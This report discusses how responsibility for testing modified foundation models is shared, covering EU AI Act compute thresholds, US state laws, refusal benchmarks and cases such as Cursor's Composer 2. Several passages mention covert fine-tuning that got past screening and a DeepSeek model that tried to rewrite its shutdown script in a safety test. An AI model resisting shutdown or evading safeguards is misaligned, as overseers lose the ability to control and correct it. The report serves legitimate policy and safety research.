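# Evaluating companies that fine-tune or build on foundation models

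## How companies modify a base model, and what evaluating one means

A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer trains on broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. Training a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts. Few firms can afford that, but many can afford to adapt an existing model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites an estimate that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on additional data or rewards, typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. By early 2025, Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of earlier ones.

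An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. When one firm trains a model, another retrains it and a third sells the result to a bank, each has information the others lack, and it is not obvious which of them should run which tests. Lawyers, engineers and regulators disagree about this, partly on principle and partly because they make different assumptions about facts that experiments could settle.

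### From developer to user

The base model is the model that the original developer trains and releases, including its safety training. (Engineers also use the term for a model that has completed only the first stage of training.) A modifier is a different organisation that changes the base model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine the model's output. An integrator builds a product around the model without changing its weights. Modifiers and integrators are both downstream companies. After them comes the deployer, such as a hospital or bank that uses the product in its operations, and then the person who types into it.

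In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) divides the chain in much the same way and notes that one firm can fill several roles. The original developer passes down a model card, which summarizes the model's training, test results and known weaknesses. The integrator relies on the card when assessing its own product, so a card with little detail makes that assessment less thorough. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two companies that fine-tuned OpenAI's models on their own legal data and now sell the results to attorneys as assistants for drafting and litigation.

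Larkfield, an invented European online retailer of household appliances, is a modifier, integrator and deployer at once. It starts from an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, or weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. It fine-tunes the model on 50,000 past conversations between customers and service staff, connects it to the company's policy documents, and lets it issue refunds of up to €200 without human approval.

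### What a downstream company can change

Larkfield's base model went through two stages of training. In pre-training, the original developer feeds a network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network predicts text well. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. In post-training, the developer trains the model on sample answers, then rewards outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly and penalises the others. The model learns to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests mostly in this stage. These behaviours depend on the same weights as everything else the model does, so a company that trains it to handle refunds well may unintentionally change which requests it refuses.

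The lightest changes leave the model's weights as they are. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the integrator places before every conversation. With retrieval, software searches a set of documents while the model runs and adds the relevant passages to its input, so Larkfield's assistant can quote a returns policy that appears nowhere in its training data. Tools let the model's output trigger actions in other software, such as a payment system. The scaffold is the code that offers the model those tools, keeps a memory and calls the model repeatedly until the task is done. Each of these parts can fail while the model works as before. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* describes an industrial maintenance assistant that endangers workers by retrieving outdated manuals, a fault that testing the model on its own would not reveal.

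Fine-tuning changes the weights. In full fine-tuning, the company updates all of them, which takes a lot of hardware for a model with 70 billion parameters. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the method Larkfield uses, needs less. It freezes an original weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, beside it, so that the layer computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. At rank 16, *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, so the pair holds 262,144 numbers, or 0.4% as many. As *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) explains, the training software then needs to keep its bulky working data only for this pair, called the adapter. Testers can also remove the adapter to recover the exact base model.

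Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of sample answers. OpenAI's customer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a process in which the customer writes a grader, a program that scores each candidate answer, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The result depends heavily on the grader. If Larkfield rewarded short conversations, it would probably get them, including some that ended because its customers gave up.

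Continued pre-training resumes training the model to predict text, using a large body of text from one field, such as a country's case law. Small adapters seem less suited to this. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites experiments on Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, in which adapters of rank 16 and 64 performed worse than full fine-tuning both in continued pre-training and in training to follow instructions. Raising the rank to 256 closed the gap only in the instruction training.

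Who can inspect the changed weights depends on where they are stored. Larkfield has both the old and the new weights on its own machines, and the original developer sees neither the customer records nor the resulting model. If a company instead fine-tunes through an API, an interface to the original developer's servers, it uploads its examples and can query the resulting model, but the original developer keeps the weights and decides how long the model stays available. OpenAI shuts down its customers' fine-tuned models along with the base models they are built on. It is also closing self-serve fine-tuning. Organisations new to fine-tuning lost access in May 2026, and no customer will be able to start a new fine-tuning job from 6 January 2027.

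Some arrangements fall in between, such as Tinker, a service from Mira Murati's company Thinking Machines. The Decoder reported at Tinker's launch that it trains LoRA adapters for open-weight models on the company's own computers. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes Inkling, a model that customers can either download in full or tune through Tinker.

### Four things an evaluation can measure

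Capability is whether a model can do something at all, such as write working malware, solve an equation, or apply a refund policy to a difficult case. More capability never hurts performance on a task, and the standard formula from educational testing reflects this. It gives the probability of success as σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the probability changes around that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

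Tendencies are what a model does when several courses are open to it, for instance whether it deceives, flatters or gambles. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that a rising curve does not fit here, because too much and too little of a tendency can both spoil the result. They multiply two curves instead:

P(success) = *A* · σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) · σ(*a*(*u* − θ))

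Here θ is the strength of the tendency. The product is high between a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u* and falls off on either side, and *A* rescales its maximum to 1. One example is a choice between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5, so a timid model and a reckless one both miss the best option. Across six families of models, tendency and capability together predicted performance better than either did alone. Larkfield's assistant can also err in either direction, by giving unearned refunds or by cheating customers.

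Safeguards are the refusals and filters meant to keep a model from giving users harmful help. Testers send the model a set of harmful requests and compute the harmful-response rate, the share it answers instead of refusing. HEx-PHI, one of the sets described in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), has 330 requests, 30 in each of 11 prohibited categories, so a single answer changes the rate by 0.3 percentage points. The rate also depends on who judges whether an answer is harmful. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), two judges' scores for harmful compliance in borderline cases correlated at only 0.356, which is a good reason not to compare different companies' published rates.

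A model that refused everything would have a perfect harmful-response rate and be useless. Testers therefore also count wrongful refusals, in which a model rejects a harmless request because it looks like a harmful one. A typical test prompt is "How do I kill a Python process?", and a Larkfield customer who asks how to kill the mould in a washing machine could be refused for the same reason. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) names two public test sets, XSTest with 250 handwritten prompts and OR-Bench with 80,000. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found several models that refused far more often on XSTest than on OR-Bench, so the two sets are not interchangeable. The two judges did agree closely about wrongful refusals, with a correlation of 0.990.

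A finished product is fit for a particular use if it does its job under its own rules. Public benchmarks can approximate a test of this. In τ-bench, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses, a simulated customer talks to an agent that works for an airline or an online shop. The agent has a written policy to follow and tools that change bookings and issue refunds. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that in τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench, some tasks require the agent to act and others require it to refuse. The agent passes only if both the final database and what it said are right.

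An agent can leave the database in the correct final state and still make a mistake. *CXBench* (2026) scores the procedure separately from the outcome, and gives the example of an agent that processes a return without asking the customer to confirm it. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) separates what an agent did from what it said about the policy. Larkfield would want both checks, since an assistant could pay a refund correctly but misstate the deadline for the next one.

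Each of these scores needs a baseline, a reference result to compare it with. Suppose Larkfield's fine-tuned model answers 20 of the 330 HEx-PHI requests, about 6%. If the base model also answered 20, the test shows no damage from the fine-tuning. If the base model answered two, Larkfield has a problem that it could find only by testing the base model too. Larkfield made three changes (training, documents and the refund tool), so it can also test after each one to see which changed the score. Hacker and Holweg also want companies to keep the base version for legal reasons, because rerunning a request that produced a harmful output helps show whether the fault came from the original model or the customisation.

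### What the original developer could have tested

Hacker and Holweg propose that the original developer test the base model in a generic setting with standard benchmarks, and that the customiser test the adapted model in the setting where it will run. For Larkfield, some tests clearly belong to one party, but others could belong to either.

| Question about Larkfield's assistant | Could the original developer have tested it before release? |
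|---|---|
| Can the underlying model help someone make a weapon or break into a computer? | Yes, for the model as released |
| Did the model refuse harmful requests before Larkfield changed it? | Yes |
| Can the model follow a written refund policy and use tools? | In general, on something like τ-bench |
| How easily does further training weaken its refusals? | In part, by fine-tuning it on sample data |
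| Does it still refuse after training on Larkfield's records? | No, those weights did not exist |
| Does it apply Larkfield's returns policy, in the current version? | No, it had no access to the documents |
| Can a persistent customer talk it into a refund that nobody owes? | Only for an imagined shop with imagined limits |

The fourth question is the contested one. Original developers sometimes test a model by modifying it as future customers might. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025 and reported that the results did not reach its high capability thresholds. This tested what a determined expert could extract, so it provides little evidence about what fine-tuning on 50,000 conversations about kettles would change by accident.

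Larkfield's knowledge is also limited. It knows little about how the original developer trained the model, and a retailer is unlikely to employ anyone who can judge an answer about pathogens. Williams and colleagues write that downstream companies may lack the access or information to find the risks they create, and that original developers cannot foresee every modification.

### Where opinions divide

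There are four views on who should test a modified model. The first is that the original developer should do most of the testing, because it has the resources and knows the model best. Williams and colleagues expect that some rules of this kind will be necessary. The second, reflected in the EU's rules for general-purpose models, is that a company that modifies a model takes on duties only if the modification is large. Third, Hacker and Holweg would consider the change in risk as well as the computing power used, so a small modification could still bring duties if it made the model more dangerous. Fourth, others would regulate the use, such as paying refunds or screening job applicants, and care much less about which model is used.

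These views rest on different guesses about the facts. If a small fine-tune can undo a model's refusals, the size of a fine-tune is a poor trigger for new duties, and the original developer's test results go out of date once someone trains the model further. If prompts, retrieval and tools can change behaviour as much as training does, rules about weights miss much of the problem. A duty to look for changes makes sense only if a company like Larkfield can find them with the staff and money it has, and a regulator can enforce that duty only if outsiders can tell that a model has changed. It also matters how much testing downstream companies already do voluntarily.

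## The case for leaving most testing to the original developer

If 1,000 companies fine-tune the same base model and each must find out whether its version could help someone make a pathogen, they will all be investigating nearly the same weights. The original developer could do the work once, with its own specialists and full access to the model, and share the result. This is the main argument for leaving testing to the original developer, and it is a good one for this kind of danger.

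Leaving most testing to the original developer would save a lot of time because evaluations are slow. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations of the gravest risks. The evaluators should have a relevant doctorate, three years of relevant experience or something similar, and may need the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. If each of the 1,000 companies had one person do a single 20-day evaluation, they would spend 20,000 working days, or about 90 years of work, on a question that one firm could settle in a month. The number of companies may also be higher than 1,000. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify OpenAI's models, grew from over 1,000 organisations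 in early 2023 to over 18,000 late that year, though many of those presumably modified nothing.

Legal economists, following Guido Calabresi, would place the duty to prevent a harm on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent it most cheaply. For harms from a model's knowledge of pathogens or hacking, that party is usually the original developer, which can also spread the expense over all its customers. Other faults are cheaper for someone else to prevent. Larkfield, for example, can check in an afternoon whether its assistant gives the right returns deadline. The argument also depends on the developer's findings about the base model staying roughly true after customers train it further.

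### Three options and a recommendation

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI describe three ways a government could address modified models, and think a combination may work best. Their term "downstream developer" covers anyone who fine-tunes a model or builds a scaffold around it, so it includes many integrators as well as modifiers.

A government could regulate these companies directly by making them register, test the modified model, restore damaged safeguards and report incidents. A regulator could then act against the firm that made a dangerous change. But the rules could reach a huge number of firms, many of them small, and some would leave the market or ignore the law. The rules might also require each firm to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If thousands of firms had to do this,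 there might be too few qualified people to write the safety cases and too few officials to review them properly.

The government could require the original developer to manage the risks of its customers' modifications. The developer would test whether likely modifications raise the risk, vet customers, monitor what they train on, and leave a safety margin for changes it cannot see. It might have to block any fine-tuning that uses more than 10% of the original training compute, or run extra checks before allowing it. This keeps the number of regulated firms small, but it gives the regulator no direct control over a customer who makes a model dangerous. A developer could also set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the rules forbid it to do itself. An overly cautious developer might ban useful modifications along with risky ones.

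The third option is to add no new rules about modification. The government would publish guidance or clarify how tort law, which lets people sue over harm caused by carelessness, applies to downstream companies. Tort law can cover harms that nobody predicted, but a claimant would have to show that a firm was careless and that this caused the harm, while the firm would hold most of the evidence. Guidance is quick to issue and may influence what courts later count as reasonable care, but nobody has to follow it.

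Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for everyone now. If a government regulates original developers at all, they recommend that the rules include duties about modification. They would place direct duties on downstream companies only after officials had looked for harm from modified models and found enough of it. In March 2025, they found verifiable examples of such harm "surprisingly scarce", and suggested that this was partly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused a harm. News reports tend to describe the misuse without saying whether anyone had altered the model. A government that waits for such evidence could wait a long time even if the harm is real.

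They also sketch limited duties for some downstream companies. A company would be covered only if its base model was already regulated and it had either knowingly altered the safeguards significantly or had other reasons to believe that the risk had become unacceptable. Such reasons include a warning from the original developer, a marked gain in ability in a dangerous field, or heavy use of compute. A covered company would have to register and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had taken steps to contain it.

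They suggest setting the compute condition very high at first, for example at 10% of the threshold that brings original developers under the rules. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations), so 10% would be 10²⁴. (The EU's own indicator for modifiers is a third of the original model's training compute.) If Larkfield's 50,000 conversations average 1,000 tokens (word fragments), the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token gives about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a fifty-thousandth of the 10²⁴ limit.

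Larkfield would probably escape the other conditions too. If its training weakened the model's refusals by accident, it did not knowingly alter anything, and if it never tested the refusals, it has no reason to believe anything is wrong. The scheme seems sensible for deliberate tampering and large gains in capability, which are its targets, but it gives companies a reason not to test for accidental damage.

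### What original developers in the EU must do

EU law puts most duties concerning the model itself on its provider, the party that places it on the market under its own name. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the AI Act's general rule, which requires every provider to keep technical documentation, including its testing methods and results. The provider must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the EU's supervisor for such models, or to national authorities. It must also prepare information for companies that intend to build the model into their own systems.

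Providers that sign the code of practice promise to supply that information within 14 days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The promise does not cover free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk. Larkfield downloaded its base model, so it may have to rely on the public model card, which may contain no safety results.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of systemic-risk models, which are those with capabilities that match the most advanced models. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, the main duty is to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. Providers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against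 theft. The code is a voluntary way of meeting these duties, and its drafters assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Future of Life Institute says enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to see how strictly the Commission applies them.

The code requires providers to think about what happens to a model after release. Under the European Commission's chapter, the risk assessment should cover the software that providers can reasonably foresee companies building around the model. Evaluators must try to bring out the model's full abilities, fine-tuning it if necessary, and must be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse it. They should also give it tools and scaffolds like those they expect it to have in use. Safeguards must be robust enough against attempts to remove them through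 further training, and providers must test whether they are.

All this concerns attackers and very large dangers. The code requires every signatory to consider four such dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. It has no specific measure on how ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning affects a model's refusals. It also doesn't cover unearned refunds, so even a provider that followed all of it would leave most of Larkfield's questions unanswered.

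The code is stricter when a provider changes its own model. If further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use materially undermines the provider's earlier reasons for calling the risk acceptable, the provider must repeat the full assessment. If the change was deliberate, it must finish the assessment before putting the new version on the market. For its most capable models, it must also give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

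A lighter process applies to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. The provider must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, find no more than minor gains on quick capability tests, and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. A downstream company would also want roughly this, a comparison with a thoroughly examined model that takes little work. But the provider must know the older model in detail, including its safeguards, and few outsiders know another developer's model that well. The required tests also measure capability, so a model that had merely stopped refusing harmful requests could pass that part of the comparison.

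Providers must also tell downstream companies where to report serious incidents. A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days to report a death, after learning that its model was involved. If the model's weights are open, the provider may never learn that another company's product is built on it.

### Tests before the weights go out

OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss is the most direct attempt to find out in advance what others could do with released weights. The researchers concentrated on biology and cybersecurity. The retrained models stayed below the company's "high" threshold and, in those two areas, also scored below o3, a closed model OpenAI already offered.

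A result like this can hold for a whole class of modifications. If a serious effort by experts does not make a model dangerously capable, a retailer's fine-tuning is unlikely to do so by accident. Williams and colleagues would allow an exemption from their proposed downstream duties where the original developer has shown that a model cannot pose unacceptable risks with its safeguards removed. However, the conclusion applies only to capability in the fields tested and to the training methods of the time.

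The Chinese developer DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December 2026 that treats releasing a model's weights as a separate decision. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that approval to offer a model through DeepSeek's website or API does not carry over to the weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that any model the company wants to release for download must also be tested without the filters on DeepSeek's own servers, because downloaders will run it without them.

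The provider's filters can make a large difference. ChinaTechNews cites a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them.

Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek assigns separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

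| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | A documented safety margin below the company's "red lines", and approval by the committee |

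A relative scale makes some sense because withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one can already be downloaded. But it also makes DeepSeek's standard depend on its rivals, since an L2 model can become L1 when another company releases a stronger model, even if the L2 model's own capabilities haven't changed. According to ChinaTechNews, the policy relies on expert judgement without fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full analyses for the top tier. A downstream company would therefore know that DeepSeek had approved a model but might not be able to check why.

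Testing without filters is also narrower than OpenAI's study. It shows how the released weights behave when someone else runs them, but they may behave differently after that person trains them further.

In October 2026 Moonshot, another Chinese developer, said it had removed cyber-related data from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, while keeping general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It still scored higher than its predecessor. Only the original developer can remove data in this way, because nobody else controls the original training data. But the model still has a lot of this ability, and the comparison does not show how much of the gap later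 training could close.

### Changes the developer cannot foresee or undo

Even a careful developer can test only with the methods it knows, and those methods improve. Williams and colleagues cite a study of techniques for improving finished models, such as better prompting, tools and fine-tuning. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. A developer that tested a model before such a technique existed could have badly underestimated the model's capabilities.

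The paper's comparison with aviation also suggests that testing by the original developer is not enough. An aircraft needs a certificate before commercial use, much as a base model might need an evaluation. If another company later wants to fit new wingtips, it must test how the change affects the whole aircraft and obtain a supplemental certificate. The manufacturer's original tests still count, and minor changes face fewer requirements, but a company making a major change has to show that the altered aircraft is safe.

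Open weights make mistakes hard to correct. The European Commission's chapter says a provider facing unacceptable risk should restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. Once thousands of people have copies, a recall would depend on all of them cooperating. AsiaOne notes that the developer is also less able to monitor use or update safeguards than it would be with a hosted service. Williams and colleagues, who favour upstream duties, concede that many of those duties would be impractical for open models.

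Putting the duty on the least-cost avoider works best if that party also bears the loss when it fails. Original developers often try to avoid that loss by contract. Williams and colleagues point to disclaimers of liability for downstream modifications, such as those in OpenAI's business terms of November 2023, and note that an indemnity clause could shift the risk in either direction. A small customer is unlikely to negotiate better terms. If the developer does most of the testing while the customer carries most of the liability, the developer has less reason to test for the problems its customers will actually have.

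Defenders of upstream testing can reply that fine-tuning through an API avoids several of these problems. The original developer keeps the weights, so it can check who the customer is, screen the training data, limit the amount of training, test the result and withdraw access. Many developers said in 2025 that they monitored customers or restricted modifications. The developer could also run the same refusal tests before and after each job and warn the customer if the score fell. This would catch some of the accidental damage that the other proposals miss.

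Screening can fail. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API so that it acted on harmful instructions, despite checks on both the training data and the model's inputs and outputs. Closer monitoring might have caught this, but it would also expose more of the customers' confidential data to their supplier. The reply also holds only while companies fine-tune through the original developer. OpenAI is closing its self-serve service, and customers who switch to training downloaded weights on their own machines will no longer face such checks.

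## The case for shifting duties only after large modifications

Once a company trains downloaded weights on its own machines, the original developer cannot see what it is doing, so the law has to specify when that company takes on duties of its own. The EU AI Act recognises that fine-tuning can turn a model into a new one, but it does not specify when the company that did the fine-tuning becomes the new model's provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company becomes a provider only if its modification is large, usually measured by computing power. This exempts almost all companies that modify models from a provider's duties.

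### The one-third threshold

In principle, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Generality is the range of tasks the model can do competently. Few companies could measure all of this, so the European Commission adds an indicator that is simple to calculate. A company should normally consider itself a provider if its modification used more than a third as much training compute as the original model.

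Larkfield may not know how much compute went into its base model. It can estimate the figure, and the Commission accepts estimates that a company believes are accurate within 30%. If Larkfield cannot make an estimate, it uses a fixed limit instead. For a systemic-risk model, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²². The lower limit is based on 10²³ because the Commission usually uses that figure to identify general-purpose models.

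The rule covers only companies that are separate from the original developer and not acting on its behalf. Fine-tuning through an API is a borderline case. The European Commission would decide these case by case and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor, which would often leave the duties with the original developer. Larkfield, however, controls its own weights. Keeping the model in-house would not exempt it either, because a model counts as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential for serving customers.

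The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them. A later Commission FAQ repeats the one-third indicator and both fallback limits unchanged.

It is less clear how far companies can rely on the compute indicator without applying the test behind it. On another page of questions and answers, the European Commission writes that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it describes simply as using more than a third of the original compute. In its guidelines, however, the Commission treats that figure as only indicative and insists on assessing each case. A small modification that plainly increased systemic risk could therefore make a company a provider, at least in principle, even though a company that read only the questions and answers would not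 expect this.

### What a new provider owes

The duties depend on the base model. If it is an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier must document only what it changed and which new data it used. Its copyright policy and public summary of training data also need to cover just the modification. A modifier based outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

If the base is a systemic-risk model, the European Commission presumes that the modified version also matches the most advanced models. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on all the duties of Article 55, including adversarial testing and protecting the weights from theft. A company that used 32% of the original compute would normally have no duties under these rules, while one that used 34% would have the same duties as a leading AI developer, including evaluations that require specialists it may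 not employ.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August, with additional questions for those with systemic-risk models. The AI Office would probably talk to a company close to the threshold before any fine was imposed. According to CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office relies mainly on technical discussions and uses its formal powers when those are not enough.

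### Why a third, and why relative

The Commission expects a modification of this size to change a model enough that authorities and downstream companies would want to know about it. It also expects such a modification to involve a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. For systemic-risk models, it also argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how so large a change will affect the risk. The original provider's duties therefore cover changes it can foresee, and the modifier becomes responsible for the others. This argument assumes that foreseeability depends on size, but a provider could fail to foresee the effect of a small change too.

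The limit was not always relative. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* gives the figure in the draft of April 2025 as about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, whatever the size of the model. Written as a formula, the estimate of six operations per weight per token is

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. Under the draft, a company could have trained a model with one billion parameters on 500 billion tokens before reaching the limit. With a 70-billion-parameter model it would have reached the limit after about 7 billion tokens.

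In the final version, *P* appears on both sides and cancels out:

6 × *P* × *D*(modification) > ⅓ × 6 × *P* × *D*(original)

*D*(modification) > ⅓ × *D*(original)

A modifier passes the threshold when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. This is what the European Commission means by treating models equally regardless of their size. The limit in FLOP is lower for small models, but they also take fewer FLOP to train, so the rule doesn't discourage anyone from using them.

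### Two companies, far apart

If Larkfield's 70-billion-parameter base model was pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens, pre-training took about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens would take about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth as much. Larkfield's 50,000 conversations contain about 50 million tokens, and it would need 100,000 times as many conversations for fine-tuning to use a third as much compute as pre-training.

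If Larkfield could not estimate the original compute, its limit would fall from 2.1 × 10²⁴, a third of 6.3 × 10²⁴, to the fallback of 3.3 × 10²², which is 63 times lower. Larkfield would still be far below that limit. A company doing continued pre-training on a large body of text might exceed it, and could become a provider because its supplier had published too little about the base model.

Cursor, an American programming-tool company, is a very different kind of modifier. When it launched a model called Composer 2 in March 2026, it did not mention that it had built it from another company's model. VentureBeat reports that a developer routed the tool's traffic through a proxy server and within hours found an identifier naming Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Cursor soon confirmed this, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake. In a statement reproduced by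 Willison (2026), Moonshot welcomed Cursor's "continued pretraining & high-compute RL [reinforcement learning] training" and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership.

According to VentureBeat, Cursor's Lee Robinson said that roughly a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's own training. Cursor's training therefore used about three times as much compute as the base model's, or nine times the one-third threshold. The comparison is not exact because, for models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights, and reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute to generate answers for grading. But Cursor would fall below the threshold only if less than a ninth of its compute counted.

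Whether Composer 2 also exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP is a separate calculation, because there the European Commission adds the compute that went into the weights a company started from. K2.5 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, and estimates for models of this kind normally count only the parameters in use. On that basis the total passes 10²⁵ if the base model saw more than about 13 trillion tokens. Moonshot has given 15.5 trillion tokens for the earlier Kimi K2 and about 15 trillion more for K2.5, which suggests these rough figures:

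| Part of the training | Estimated compute |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, including Kimi K2 | 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Cursor's own training, at three times the base | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Composer 2 in total | 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

So the base model was probably below the systemic-risk threshold, and Composer 2 was probably above it. The estimate could be far off because it depends on Robinson's rounded fraction and on the Commission's formula for models that use all their parameters at once.

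It also does not show that Cursor broke any rule. Passing 10²⁵ creates only a presumption, and a provider can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. A model that can do only a narrow set of tasks is not general-purpose, although it is debatable whether a model that writes software on request is that narrow. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* also directs providers to submit notifications through a confidential platform, so notifications are not public announcements.

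Cursor used the same base for its next model, Composer 2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the company fine-tuned Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. Cursor did not disclose the additional training data or the model that generated the tasks, and the task count cannot be converted into FLOP without knowing how long each task was. Cursor is also training new models from scratch. It would be the original developer of those models, so the one-third threshold would not apply to them.

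### California and New York

Two American states also use compute to decide which developers they regulate, but their threshold is 10²⁶ operations and they have no separate test for companies that modify existing models. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, counts the compute used in the original training run together with that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer makes to an earlier model.

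On its own, counting the original training compute toward the threshold could make a retailer a frontier developer. If Larkfield fine-tuned a model that had taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the result would be above the threshold however little compute Larkfield had added. SB 53 avoids this by requiring that a frontier developer has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute on the model to meet the threshold, so Larkfield would seem not to qualify. The position is less clear for a company that adds 8 × 10²⁵ operations to a model that took 5 × 10²⁵, since the total is above the threshold but neither company's share is.

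New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different definition. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train, plus some cheaper models distilled from them (trained on their outputs). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law, including in how it counts later training. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

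| Rule | Threshold | Compute that counts |
|---|---|---|
| EU, for becoming a provider | A third of the original model's compute | The modification |
| EU, for presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | The base model and all later training |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | The original run and later modifications, if the developer itself used that much |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ operations | Much the same as in California |

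Composer 2, at an estimated 2.3 × 10²⁵, would have less than a quarter of the compute needed for either state's law to apply.

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise the EU's 10²⁵ threshold to ease the burden on local firms. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. A review was on the agenda, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). Raising the threshold would also affect modifiers, because the fallback limit for modifying systemic-risk models is a third of it.

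### The argument for a bright line

Compute may be a crude measure, but a company can calculate it before training starts. Larkfield needs only the number of tokens it will train on, which it can count, and the number the original developer trained on, which may be in the base model's documentation. It doesn't need a test set, a judge to score the answers, or a pathogen expert. Under a rule based on behaviour, the company would have to do much of the evaluation to find out whether it was required.

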